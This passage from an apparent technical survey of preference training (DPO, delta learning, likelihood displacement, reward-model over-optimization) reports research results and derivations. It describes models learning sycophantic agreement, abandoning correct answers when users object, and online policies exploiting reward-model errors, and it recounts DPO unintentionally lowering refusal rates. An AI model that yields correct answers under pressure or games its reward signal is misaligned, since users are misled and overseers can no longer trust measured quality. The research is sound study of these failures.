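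Evidence from ordinary preference data came earlier and is less direct. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and similar methods, and regressed the implicit reward on length. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference policy by a tighter KL penalty. They concluded that policies with less capacity or a tighter KL constraint rely more on simple features. Both findings fit the idea that length is easy to learn and quality is hard. But the regression alone can't show that a policy overvalues length. In the example where length has no weight, length would still explain a quarter of the variance in implicit reward, because longer responses tend to be better.

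### When authorship decides the label

The cancellation depends on annotators who compare two responses and judge them by quality. Some large datasets have no such annotators. Their developers mark a large model's responses as chosen and those of a small model from the same family as rejected. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the difference in quality provides a sufficient training signal.

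For such data the best possible reward has a simple form. If $p_C$ is the probability that the large model writes a response and $p_R$ the probability that the small one does, then the score that best predicts the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, and the optimum of standard DPO is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Every difference between the two models counts in this formula, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

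Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on how much a single habit reveals. If the chosen model shows some feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a fraction $p_r$, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a large model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the small model paired with it uses them 30% of the time, bullet points predict the label with 75% accuracy. Averaging over the whole dataset can conceal this kind of bias. Suppose the large model uses headings 40 points more often than the small one for mathematics and 40 points less often for code, and the two subjects are equally common. Headings then look neutral overall, but a policy that can distinguish mathematics from code can still use them to predict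 the label with 70% accuracy in each subject.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated where the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from AllenAI, learned to give in to users. They used the intermediate checkpoints and training data that AllenAI had published. In their test, the model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The user then objects without offering an alternative, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or by claiming that a textbook disagrees. The test uses 11 different objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of correct answers that the model then changes to wrong ones.

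Before DPO, when the model had only learned to imitate example answers, the rate was 12%. It rose to 32% after DPO and was about 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The DPO data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The other followed the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Training on the GPT-4.1 part alone gave a rate of 21%. Training on the delta learning part alone gave a higher rate than the full mixture did (35% in the paper's text, 38.1% in its results table). When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

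The swap shows that the direction of the labels caused the increase, but it is not a fix. The model with reversed labels also dropped from 56% to 39% on the full MMLU test, partly because it had picked up the small model's rambling style and, in about a fifth of cases, ran out of space before answering.

Nothing in the pairs looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of them have more than one turn, and just 11 involve a user correcting a fact. In those, the user usually asks the model to update something it had missed, and both responses comply. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's stance. Agreement was slightly rarer in chosen responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Someone counting overt agreement in this dataset would have predicted that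 DPO would make the model less sycophantic.

What did predict the outcome was the behaviour of the two models that wrote the pairs. The researchers regenerated the responses with 15 pairs of teachers, drawn from nine models in three families, and trained a new student on each. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' own rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. These are some of the results, for students that all started at 12.5%:

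| Teacher of chosen responses (own rate) | Teacher of rejected responses (own rate) | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
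| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Simple imitation can't explain the second row. Qwen3-14B gives in 5.3% of the time, but a student trained to prefer its responses gives in seven times as often. That makes sense if DPO learns the ratio between two teachers, since a behavior can be uncommon in one teacher and still be far more common there than in the other.

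The third row fits less well, because the chosen teacher was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one and the student's rate still nearly doubled. Larger Qwen models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their response to pressure, so some of the correlation may come from a general gap in ability or style. The OLMo-2 rows help a little to separate these explanations, because the smaller model in that family is more sycophantic. Choosing it over the larger one gave the higher rate, as the ratio predicts, but only by 6 points.

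Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected responses, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, produced rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, though the highest figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second answers were unreadable. Imitating the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%. Most of the increase therefore came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the particular DPO formula mattered little.

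Attempts to remove the responsible pairs failed. One method compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO and looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. Its developers had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000 pairs, but deleting up to 60,000 had little effect here. Another method scores pairs by how much more likely the chosen response becomes, relative to the rejected one, when the model is instructed to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points compared with training on a random 25,000, and it made no difference at OLMo's own training settings.

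The rate rose with the number of random single-pair examples, from 14% at 10,000 to 27% at 50,000 and 33% at 100,000. Each pair apparently reflects a little of the difference between the teachers. Extra data made the problem worse in OLMo 3, as one would expect of a policy that had not yet reached the resting point, whereas in Moya and colleagues' small network it only failed to help.

The exploit in this case came with the data, because no live reward model was involved and the labels determined the direction of the change. But only someone who tested the teachers could see it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that counting the pairs would reveal any inherited exploit.

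The headline figure shows only that DPO taught the model to abandon a correct answer when the user contradicted it without proposing another. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections in which the user named a specific wrong answer. The model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, compared with 96.7% after it. The two Qwen teachers hardly differ on these objections (54% for the large one, 59% for the small), so a theory based on their ratio would not predict an increase there either. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study tested no other form of sycophancy.

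### Penalizing length

The most direct remedy targets one known feature. Length-regularized DPO, which Ryan Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length from the reward. This adds the term $\lambda(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the length of a response. The term accounts for part of the annotators' preference for length, so the policy absorbs less of it. In the log-linear model, if annotators give length a weight of $b$, the policy's weight becomes $(b-\lambda)/\beta$. Setting $\lambda = b$ removes the bias completely, while a larger $\lambda$ makes the policy favor short responses. Choosing $\lambda$ correctly requires knowing $b$, which can't be determined from a count of wins, and a correction can easily overshoot, as it apparently did in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

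Rafailov and colleagues tried the length penalty on the Reddit summaries, but it did not remove over-optimization. Quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. A length penalty does not affect other spurious features, nor does it prevent the drift that DPO shows even when there is no spurious feature.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data as evidence that a spurious feature doesn't matter. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in that feature, and a coin toss decides which one is labeled as chosen. Because the labels are random, ties add nothing to the mean difference $\mu$, but they do add to $\Sigma$ in the spurious direction, so the loss penalizes any policy that prefers one side of a tie. The ordinary DPO loss can be used on ties without modification.

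Suppose that in the earlier examples, ties make up 30% of the training pairs, and their squared differences in length are five times as large as in ordinary pairs. Where the annotators were biased, the weight on length falls from 0.04 to about 0.010 and the weight on quality rises from 0.08 to 0.095. Where they were unbiased and the model could measure quality, the ties do no harm, because the weight on quality stays at 0.1 and the weight on length at 0. Ties can do harm in the remaining case, where length was making up for a poor measure of quality, because the policy then loses some real information.

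In the hotel task, by contrast, accuracy on familiar comparisons stayed at 92% with 30% ties. Accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when the spurious details were uninformative, and from 64% to 87% when they were reversed. In these ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best value of every spurious detail and the other had the worst. When the spurious details in the ties instead followed the small remaining differences in value, accuracy with reversed details reached only 77%. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the pairs ties added 11 points, and raising the share to 50% added another 11.

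Good ties take effort to make, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) shows which ones are worth having for log-linear policies. Let $m$ be the difference in a trained policy's implicit reward between the two responses in a tie. Averaged over both ways of labeling the tie, its gradient has strength $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(m/2)$ times the feature difference. If the policy is already indifferent between the responses, $m$ is zero and the tie has no average effect on training.

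The ideal selection also depends on whether the push points against the policy's existing bias, which requires gradients and an estimate of the loss curvature. Ranking ties by the size of $m$ takes much less computation. The paper proves that this ranking is the best rule that uses only the margins, if the feature differences follow a suitable Gaussian distribution.

The selection rule worked in practice. On a version of the hotel task with reversed details, training with 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the chosen responses were safer, and the researchers had added extra emojis to them. On a test that reversed this pattern, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The developer has to train twice, first to obtain the margins and then from scratch with the selected ties included.

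Both papers on ties used spurious features that the researchers had planted or could change at will. A developer could create ties for length or formatting by rewriting responses, though it is hard to do this without also changing their quality. It is less clear what a tie meant to counter OLMo 3's sycophancy would look like, since no one can identify the feature of the preference pairs that transmits it.

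### Varying the authors

For signals of that kind, the better remedy is to keep the label from being predictable from which model wrote the response. The evidence on sycophancy supports this. Tülu 3, an earlier open model, was trained with DPO on judged responses from many models, and its rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27%. They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool.

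Curci and colleagues found a similar pattern in general performance. When they trained a small OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, with responses from many models and labels from a judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With the same prompts but responses from single pairs of models, the average change was −0.14 points. That comparison changed both the number of models writing responses and the source of the labels. But they also found that adding more models to write responses, while using no judge and always choosing the larger model's response, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. OLMo 3's developers still used single-pair data alongside judged data because they found that each added something the other lacked.

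Drawing responses from a pool of models makes each model's habits less consistently associated with the chosen response. When a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, the average gap $p_c - p_r$ shrinks toward zero. Curci and colleagues show that the gap vanishes only if the habit is unrelated to quality across the pool. If stronger models generally write longer answers, longer answers will still be chosen more often, no matter how many models contribute or how fairly the judge compares them.

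## How offline training drifts to responses nobody compared

The errors described so far start from a difference between chosen and rejected responses. DPO can also go wrong without such a difference, because its loss does not directly constrain responses outside the pairs.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an early sign of this drift in a small run that trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from the HH-RLHF data for a thousand passes. The average log-probability of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, as intended. But the average for the chosen responses also fell, from −247.2 to −308.3, so the model became far less likely to write the responses that annotators preferred. The loss still improved because the gap between the two averages widened from 11.7 to 128.6.

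Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must have become more likely. The chosen strings had almost no probability to lose, since a log-probability of −247 means about one chance in $10^{107}$. Nearly all of the policy's probability lay on responses outside the pairs from the start, and quality depends on which of those became more likely.

### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios. If training halves the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, that difference stays the same, so the loss doesn't change, no matter which other responses gain the freed probability.

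Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one the reverse. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. This is true of the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1), where the policy always gives the response that nobody compared. The loss is the same whether that response is excellent or gibberish.

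The example is less special than its contradictory labels make it look. Rafailov and colleagues offer them as a way to meet the harder of two conditions in their proof, but a single consistent label also meets it. The second label only gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite ratio. IPO has such a minimum with one label, and it also fixes only the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$, leaving the probability of $y_3$ undetermined. In general, comparisons among $k$ responses to a prompt can fix at most $k-1$ differences between them, so their combined probability remains undetermined no matter how many annotators agree.

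*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when every response has a positive probability under the reference policy and some chance of being compared. Real datasets typically have only two responses per prompt, so most possible responses are never compared.

Rafailov and colleagues studied where training moves probability, using a tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each among three actions. There are only 27 possible paths, so they could track the probability of every one. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method whose loss stops falling once the margin is wide enough), each with three values of $\beta$. Training often moved a large share of the probability onto a few paths outside the pair. The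 results varied a lot between runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine the outcome, and in some DPO runs the preferred path kept much of its probability.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how quality changed during training on the Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same three methods and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO.

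These 2024 results come from small models, but they established that over-optimization doesn't require a live reward model, though not what causes it. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, win rates followed a curve of the form $d(a - b\log d)$, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier fitted to online training. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the shared formula is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Drift and inherited biases can also both grow as the policy moves, and the curves don't separate their effects.

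They also found that, for DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate. Training loss predicted win rate no better. A policy could therefore drift toward worse writing without any sign of it on the pairs.

### Which policies minimize the loss

Xu and colleagues set out to prove that DPO permits failures that PPO does not. Half of their theorem follows from the algebra used to derive DPO. Suppose a reward model $r$ minimizes its loss on the pairs, and PPO finds the best policy for $r$. The implicit reward of that policy equals $r$ up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels within a pair. The policy therefore has the lowest possible DPO loss, even if it exploits an error in $r$.

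For the other half, they need a policy that minimizes the DPO loss and that PPO can't produce. Their example has one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is minimized whenever $b = 0$, even if the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 90%. PPO's optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a positive factor, so it can't put any probability on $y_3$, which has zero probability under the reference policy.

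The example depends on $y_3$ having a reference probability of exactly zero, which doesn't happen in practice because a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. If $y_3$ had a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that scored $y_3$ about 1.5 points above $y_1$ would lead PPO to the same 9-to-1 preference for $y_3$. The pairs don't rule out that score, because none of them contains $y_3$. When the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and the reward model can take any form, each policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also PPO's optimum for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so the strict half of the theorem no longer holds.

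In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to the example for two other reasons. The example allows the learned reward to be wrong by any amount, and it treats the preference for $y_1$ as certain, which would require an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. They assume instead that true rewards are bounded and that DPO's implicit reward is accurate, on average, for responses drawn from the reference policy.

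DPO can still fail under these assumptions. Suppose the reference policy produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the implicit reward of both is too low by a small amount $e$. Each then gets $\exp(-e/\beta)$ times its ideal probability, and $y_3$ gets the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, $y_3$ gets 9.5% of the probability when $e$ is 0.01 and 63% when $e$ is 0.1. Because the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

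This repaired example also relies on $y_3$ having a reference probability of zero. If that probability were one in a million, producing $y_3$ 9.5% of the time would add only about 0.11 points to the policy's KL penalty. The policy could still be bad, but only if $y_3$ were a bad response, and even then by a limited amount.

Song and colleagues analyze how much coverage each kind of training needs. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, assuming that the reference policy generated the responses in the pairs. Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, which means that this ratio is at most $C$ for every possible policy. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is then at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

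For online training with a KL penalty, the limit has to hold only for policies within a certain divergence of the reference (local coverage). If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy can't give up more in KL penalty than it gains in reward, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

DPO has no comparable bound, since its implicit reward can take any value on responses outside the preference pairs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores would break the online guarantee too. They consider such a model unrealistic, because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

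Both guarantees are numerically weak for long text. Global coverage requires $C$ to be at least one over the probability of the rarest response, which is more than $10^{107}$ for answers like those in the GPT-2 run. For the online guarantee, scores of up to 5 and $\beta = 0.1$ allow a divergence of 100, more than DPO reached in Song and colleagues' experiments. They also note that a bounded divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios for individual responses. The theory explains why a penalty computed on the policy's own responses helps, but it doesn't predict how much.

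### Which policies training reaches

A policy can minimize the DPO loss even if training would never reach it. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that if each prompt has a single labeled pair, the policies that minimize this loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. Trained models nevertheless stay closer to the reference when $\beta$ is larger. Hu and colleagues attribute this to early stopping and other implicit constraints that keep training from reaching a minimum.

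The result also depends on the starting point and the form of the policy. If a policy stores a separate adjustable score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, a gradient step on one pair raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The chosen response therefore always gains probability. If Xu and colleagues' example started from (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), training such a policy would move it steadily toward (1, 0, 0) and never approach (0.1, 0, 0.9), although both have the same loss.

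A change that favors one response also affects every response with a similar internal representation, because a language model doesn't store a separate score for each one. This can lower the probability of the chosen response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

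The theory is easiest to follow for one-word answers. The model represents the prompt as a vector $h$, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector, $W_z$. Training to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way. In a one-dimensional example, the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" might be +1, −1 and −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" then pushes $h$ in the positive direction, since −1 minus −2 is +1. A step of size one lowers the score of "Never" by two and "No" by one, and raises "Yes" by one. The loss falls because "Never" drops further than "No", but once "Never" is rare, such a step mostly moves probability from "No" to "Yes".

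Razin and colleagues found this in real models, after training each one with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
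| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row has the largest fall and does no harm. The size of the displacement is therefore a poor guide to its seriousness.

In a second, more practical experiment, the researchers tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. On the training prompts, DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal in favor of a similar one, as with "No" and "Never". Training only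 on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

Longer responses make it harder to predict which text will gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that DPO on fixed pairs concentrates probability on the sequence the policy already considers most likely, while the other responses tracked in the paper, including chosen ones, become less likely. This squeezing effect is stronger when training pushes down responses that are already improbable, as rejected responses are late in a run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a compatible theorem that, in a single gradient step, outputs with a high initial probability are especially likely to gain more.

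So drift can end in either strange or ordinary text. In the examples with three responses, probability moves to something the reference policy would never write, whereas squeezing makes the policy repeat what it would probably have written anyway, including its mistakes.

### When drift helps

A policy can improve even as the chosen responses become less likely. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first rose as this happened, and fell only later. The best response to a prompt is often missing from the dataset, so a policy has to move probability to responses outside the pairs to produce it.

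Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features. The training pairs covered only 50 of the responses, and the best response was among the other 50. DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best one, because what it had learned about the features generalized to responses outside the training pairs. An online method did the same.

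A repeat of the DPO run used 500 responses that had no features in common, so nothing learned about one applied to another. The average probability of uncompared responses rose again, although their rewards could be anything. This rise is harder to explain, because plain gradient descent on separate scores should lower the average when all responses start out equally likely. Some other detail of the set-up probably matters. The first experiment still shows that shifting probability to uncompared responses is useful when the model generalizes correctly from the pairs.

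The total log-probability may also exaggerate part of the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how the log-probabilities of individual tokens changed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response had typically fallen by about 10. A few such tokens can make a whole response improbable even when most of its tokens remain likely under the policy. Im and colleagues think this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers even as it lowers the likelihood of the chosen responses.

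### Repairs

Developers can remove the pairs that cause displacement, or add the constraint that the DPO loss lacks.

Razin and colleagues removed pairs. Their theory gives a measure of how similar two responses look to a particular model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

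$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

On UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the probability of chosen responses more, in exactly the predicted order for all three models. Subsets with low scores raised that probability. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy, an extra term in the loss that rewards imitating the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept, so the method required discarding most of the dataset.

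Song and colleagues added a constraint. Their method, HyPO, combines the DPO loss on stored pairs with a KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. Nobody labels or scores those responses, so the method needs no reward model. These are their results on the Reddit summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
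| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO's result is some of the best evidence that drift itself harms quality, because the preference pairs are the same and the fresh text adds no information about what people like. But the penalty could also have helped by reducing the policy's use of inherited biases. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO.

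Im and colleagues keep training offline and penalize any change in the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, after adjusting for length. This adds the missing constraint for each pair, but the policy can still shift probability among the other responses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplified regularizer in DPO. The complete regularizer would also determine the probabilities of uncompared responses, but computing it requires going through every possible response, so the paper's method approximates it.

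Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the divergence instead. They prove that the DPO loss fits the original problem and a second one equally well. The second problem penalizes departures from the reference only for responses in the dataset. In that problem, if some uncompared response has at least as high a reward as those in the pair, the optimum cuts the probability of both compared responses to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original value. This happens because the KL penalty uses $t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of new to old probability, and $t\log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$. Their replacement, $(\log t)^2/2$, is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability hasn't changed.

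The proof shows that the loss permits displacement, since the original problem fits it as well, and the new loss still fixes only one number per pair. In practice, Pipano and colleagues found less displacement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct than with DPO, and performance was competitive.

No fix for displacement has become standard. *ACPO* (2026) found that the probability of chosen responses also falls when DPO trains models that handle images as well as text, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

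### Neither inherited nor discovered

The refusal experiment shows why drift is a separate kind of error. Whenever one response refused and the other complied, the label favored the refusal, so a count of the labels would have led us to expect more refusals. The policy also did not discover compliance by trying it and receiving a high score, because DPO never scored a new response.

Razin and colleagues could still identify the responsible pairs before training, but only by using the model. Edit distance, which compares only the texts, did not predict displacement, so pairs that were harmless for one model could harm another. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 was different because it was already present in the models that wrote the responses.

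Drift and discovered exploits have a cause in common, since preference pairs do not determine a reward model's scores or a policy's probabilities for uncompared responses. Xu and colleagues found both problems in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. The reward model gave high scores to some responses that the pairs did not cover, and DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of these responses low because its KL penalty outweighed the mistaken scores. If the scoring errors had been larger or the penalty weaker, PPO would have exploited those errors.

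## How an online policy finds errors in a reward model

Training moves an online policy toward outputs that its reward model scores highly. This improves the policy but also leads it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### The sampling loop

Each round starts with the current policy writing a batch of responses, which the reward model scores. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline $b$, roughly the score it expects for that prompt. It raises the probability of responses that beat the baseline and lowers the probability of those that fall short. The changed policy then writes the next batch. On average, the policy's weights move in the direction

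$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead uses the mean score of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. Neither algorithm receives information about why a response scored well, so an overrated response gains probability just as a better one would.

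The effect is easiest to follow if each round simply multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of response to a prompt, and the reward model scores two of them correctly:

| Round | Ordinary (score 0, worth 0) | Good (score 1, worth 1) | Overrated (score 3, worth −2) | Average score | Average true reward |
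|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 18.2% | 73.6% | 2.39 | −1.29 |

Each round multiplies the overrated response's probability relative to the good one's by about 7.4, but at first the overrated response is too rare to affect the average. A developer who checked quality after one round would find a real improvement. After two rounds the policy is worse than when it started, even though its score is still rising.

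After $t$ rounds, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t r}$, which is also the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1/t$. In this idealized setting, training longer without a penalty therefore produces the same sequence of policies as weakening the penalty. Real training differs because a policy can learn only from the responses it writes.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for what the optimal policy gains in true reward, $q$, when it trains on an imperfect score, $r$:

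$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(q,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

Training helps only if the true reward has a positive covariance with $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is large, this exponential is nearly linear in the score, and ordinary responses determine the covariance. When $\beta$ is small, a few top-scoring responses determine it, and the reward model's accuracy on the rest hardly matters. A reward model can therefore do well on a test set of typical responses and still be a poor target for training with a small $\beta$.

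The loop also changes which responses the reward model has to judge. The reward model learned from text that earlier policies wrote, and every round moves the policy further from that text. To measure the consequences, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out Reddit summaries, accuracy barely differed among the 25, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

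But the models agreed much less on which response was best. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. RLHF lowered the agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. All 25 models had learned from the same pairs, so the differences came from chance in training rather than from the labels.

### Measuring over-optimization with a gold model

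*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) laid the groundwork for measuring this process. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its responses.

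With PPO, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant fitted to the data, not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where it equals $\beta d$. It falls back to its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, or at about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

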